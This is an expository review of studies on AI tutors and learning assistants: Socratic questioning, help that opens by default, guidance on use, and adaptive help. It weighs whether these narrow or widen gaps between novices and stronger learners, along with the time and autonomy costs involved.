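Participants practised on three similar problems, such as one about a yard with a gate or one about a pen with two kinds of fence. One group saw only the correct answer. A second read a general explanation, and a third also read an explanation of their own mistake. A fourth talked to a Socratic tutor. The tutor withheld the answer and broke the problem into smaller questions.

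People who used the tutor scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on test questions like those they had practised than people who read explanations. They also found the session more interesting, less frustrating and less burdensome, although it took nearly twice as long. Asher and colleagues had predicted the extra time, but they had also expected the tutor to feel more burdensome and teach people no more than explanations. They suggest that effort is rewarding when it ends in success, and participants corrected 64 per cent of their errors through the dialogue. Eleftheriou and colleagues similarly found that extra steps in a study tool could improve understanding without necessarily adding frustration.

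These results show that novices can benefit from questions if the questions are small enough to answer. Participants were paid for a single short session and couldn't switch to a chatbot that simply answers, so the trial doesn't show whether novices would choose such a tutor at home. It also excluded people who already had the skill, so it can't show whether the tutor narrows or widens the gap between them and novices. The results may not carry over to doubtful news stories, which rarely have a single correct answer that a tutor can lead the reader towards.

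Questioning can also go on too long. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in British schools in which human tutors checked an AI tutor's messages before students saw them. The tutors often had to step in because the AI kept asking Socratic questions after a student had lost patience. A student who already has the answer may see little point in explaining it again.

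### Who gains when everyone engages

Ceci and Papierno hold that a programme open to everyone always does more for people who are already well off, and *Unequal Gain of Equal Resources across Racial Groups* endorses their view. Research on practice software gives this view some support. Oreopoulos and Low cite a study in which weaker students appeared to learn less from each hour on Khan Academy.

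The students least likely to make an effort do not necessarily gain least from an AI tutor's explanations. *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019) studied a tutoring system that explained why it had given students a hint. Students low in conscientiousness (being organised and dedicated to goals) learned more when they had these explanations, while more conscientious students did not. Students low in need for cognition (the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking) paid less attention to the explanations.

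The evidence on assistants that prompt evaluation is just as mixed. Critiques of people's house-price predictions reduced shared mistakes mainly among graduates and people who knew the market. In the food-replacement experiment, Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing helped people high in need for cognition more, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

An assistant that supplies answers might narrow the gap in assisted performance because users have to do so little themselves. In the Bocconi trial, ordinary ChatGPT brought novices' recommendations closer to those of experts, but the trial did not test the novices without it. A school that wants students to produce equally good work now might therefore choose a different assistant from a school that wants them to reason equally well later.

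### Opening the help by default

The simplest way to help people who don't ask for help is to show it to them anyway. Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, tested this with students low in both need for cognition and conscientiousness. The students used a tutoring system to learn an algorithm for problems such as Sudoku, in which every value has to obey certain rules. Some had to click a button to see why the system had given them a hint. For others, the explanation opened automatically, and if they closed it within 27 seconds, a message encouraged them to keep reading.

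Of the 20 students who saw the explanation automatically, 14 went on to read further pages, compared with 3 of the 16 who had to click. The first group also achieved about 70 per cent of the possible improvement on the final test, compared with 20 per cent in the second. The encouraging message probably contributed little, because seven of the ten students who saw it dismissed it.

The difference in learning is implausibly large (d = 2.88), especially since the explanations covered how the system chose its hints, not the algorithm students were learning. The experiment had so few students that the true effect is probably much smaller. It also included nobody high in either trait, so it cannot show whether the default narrows the gap between students who are high in these traits and those who are not.

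A similar change to Khanmigo had no visible effect. On 29 January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor open by itself shortly after a page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it, including after mistakes, or in how much they wrote. This was a before-and-after comparison, not an experiment. The results might differ because students can read an explanation as soon as a window opens, but a Socratic tutor needs them to reply. Some students may also have read Khanmigo's messages without answering, which the records would not count as use.

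A stronger version builds help into the exercise, so that students receive it after a mistake without having to ask. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) found that this help made a student's next attempt more likely to be correct but increased the time spent on each question. The most encouraging gains on a later test were only marginally significant and were mainly on material that students had practised.

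### Requiring people to take part

Teachers can require students to use an AI tool, but students can still give it minimal answers such as "idk". In the opinion article *Want Students to Think With AI?*, Kentz (2026) argues that schools should therefore grade students' conversations with AI. Kentz and a colleague tried this with 21 students in Switzerland, who helped write the marking criteria and then handed in their full conversations with ChatGPT. Afterwards, 18 said their approach to AI had changed, and the number who felt completely confident of getting good responses rose from 2 to 11.

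Kentz acknowledges that the pilot had no control group and relied mostly on students' self-reports. Two students became much more confident but also dismissive. Grading is also possible only in a classroom, since nobody can grade an adult's conversation about a post on a town forum.

Having a person encourage children to use a tool is a less coercive approach. A study of an AI reading tutor, described in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), randomly assigned children to work alone or with a trained helper who could motivate them and solve technical problems. According to LA School Report, children used the tutor for an average of about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, instead of the planned two 30-minute sessions. Oreopoulos and Low report that the human support increased use but did not raise achievement. Use was so low that even a large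 relative increase might not have affected reading scores.

### Teaching people how to use the assistant

Using a tool more doesn't help people much if they use it badly. *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) separated how much students used a tool from how well they used it, in two trials with econometrics students at a selective university in Chile. All the students could use a study assistant built on ChatGPT with their course materials.

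Before the midterm exam, a randomly chosen third of the students received three messages encouraging them to use the assistant. Among the 303 students analysed, the messages raised the share who reported using it from 51 per cent to about 62 per cent, though the increase was only marginally significant. Midterm grades hardly changed (0.05 standard deviations).

Before the final exam, Gallegos randomly assigned students again, and about half received three emails on how to learn with the assistant. The emails recommended working through problems step by step, gave prompts for generating practice questions and feedback, and told students to verify the answers. Among the 289 students analysed, the emails raised exam grades by about 0.22 standard deviations (p = .032) and the share who passed by 13 percentage points, from 65 per cent.

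Business students gained on open exam questions that required structured reasoning, but their multiple-choice scores barely changed. The higher pass rate means that some of the benefit must have gone to students near the pass mark, not only to the best students. An average effect doesn't show whether the weakest students gained as much as the strongest.

Gallegos concludes that guidance matters more than adoption. The trials make this plausible but don't establish it. The two effects on grades differ by about 0.17 standard deviations, with a standard error of about 0.15, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The final exam also had higher stakes, which may have made students more willing to follow any advice. The emails may have worked partly by telling students how to study, since practising and checking answers are useful with or without AI. About a third of the control group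 reported seeing the guidance too, so the trial may understate its effect.

Teachers can also design the assistant around their own students. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, randomly assigned classes to start using instructor-designed AI tools either immediately or a term later. In the trial of 7,200 students, the tools raised scores on exams taken without AI by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations, depending on the analysis. Many instructors required students to attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before seeing an answer.

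Even so, about half of the 25 instructors interviewed said use was uneven or depended on the situation. One said that "some people used it a lot, while the rest used it once". The average gain can be large even when use is very unequal, and the trial does not show which students accounted for it. The trial mainly covered applied science and mathematics, so its result is only indirect evidence about judging information.

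### Adapting the help to each person

An assistant could instead give different people different kinds of help, as Buçinca and colleagues tried in 2024 with the questions about exercise. They first collected data from 142 people who received various kinds of help: no advice, advice on demand, an explanation alone, or a recommendation with an explanation. A *reinforcement learning* program then identified which kind had led to the best results in each situation, taking into account the person's need for cognition. One version of the program was designed to improve the accuracy of people's answers while they had the AI, and another to improve learning, measured by a later test without it.

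In the first experiment, with 316 people, those low in need for cognition did better on the unaided test after using the version of the AI help meant to improve learning than after using the version meant to improve accuracy (p = .02). People high in need for cognition learned about equally with both. This would narrow a gap in skill, but the learning version did no better than always showing everyone a recommendation and an explanation (p = .80 for the low group). In the second experiment, with 964 people, no version of the help reliably improved learning over the others.

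The accuracy version worked much better. In both experiments, people high and low in need for cognition answered more questions correctly with it than when they always saw a recommendation and an explanation. But it succeeded mainly by withholding advice when the AI was wrong, and the help it selected did not differ reliably between the two groups (p = .10), so it adapted more to the question than to the person. Withholding advice in this way requires a way to predict when the AI is likely to be wrong.

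A simpler adaptation for novices is to ask less at once, as Tian and colleagues proposed after their house-price experiment. The fencing trial supports breaking a problem into smaller questions, but it didn't compare easy questions with hard ones. Nobody appears to have tested whether prompts that ask less help novices judge claims or narrow the gap between them and people who already reason well.

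### Time, choice and paternalism

All these remedies take time, which may burden some people more than others. Asher and colleagues' tutor nearly doubled the length of the session. The other participants could have used that time for more practice problems, so the trial doesn't show that the dialogue was the best use of it. *Inequalities in the uptake of, adherence to and effectiveness of behavioural weight management interventions* lists lack of time among the reasons people drop out of health programmes. Two extra minutes per claim matter much more to someone checking a phone between two jobs than to a retired person reading the news.

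Compulsory prompts also override what people want. Most people who received critiques of their house-price predictions said they would have preferred a recommendation. They may be wrong about what would help them learn, but they may not be trying to learn. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together needs a reliable answer, and a lesson in evaluating evidence could delay it.

Learning and accuracy can conflict even within one task. In the second exercise experiment, when people low in need for cognition got explanations alone, they learned more than when they got explanations with recommendations (p = .04), but they also followed the AI's mistakes more often (p = .04). A designer who chooses explanations alone accepts some loss of accuracy now so that these users can build skill, which they may not have asked for.

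Adapting help to personality also raises concerns about how people are classified. Buçinca and colleagues sorted people with a four-question test and a cut-off, so two people with almost identical scores could receive different help. Bahel and colleagues want future systems to infer traits from what users click and where they look. Users would not have to fill in a questionnaire, but an assistant would estimate their willingness to think, perhaps without their knowledge, and adjust its help accordingly.

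An assistant could avoid labelling people by responding to their work, as a tutor does when it helps after an error. People who make more mistakes would then get more help, whatever their personality. This is harder with news and arguments, because the assistant may not know the right answer, but it could still respond when someone gives no reason or hasn't checked a source. Users could also keep a button that skips the questions and shows the verdict. That would protect their freedom to choose but bring back some of the inequality. In Maier and colleagues' experiment with fractions, anyone could ask for the complete answer, and people low in need for cognition did so more often.
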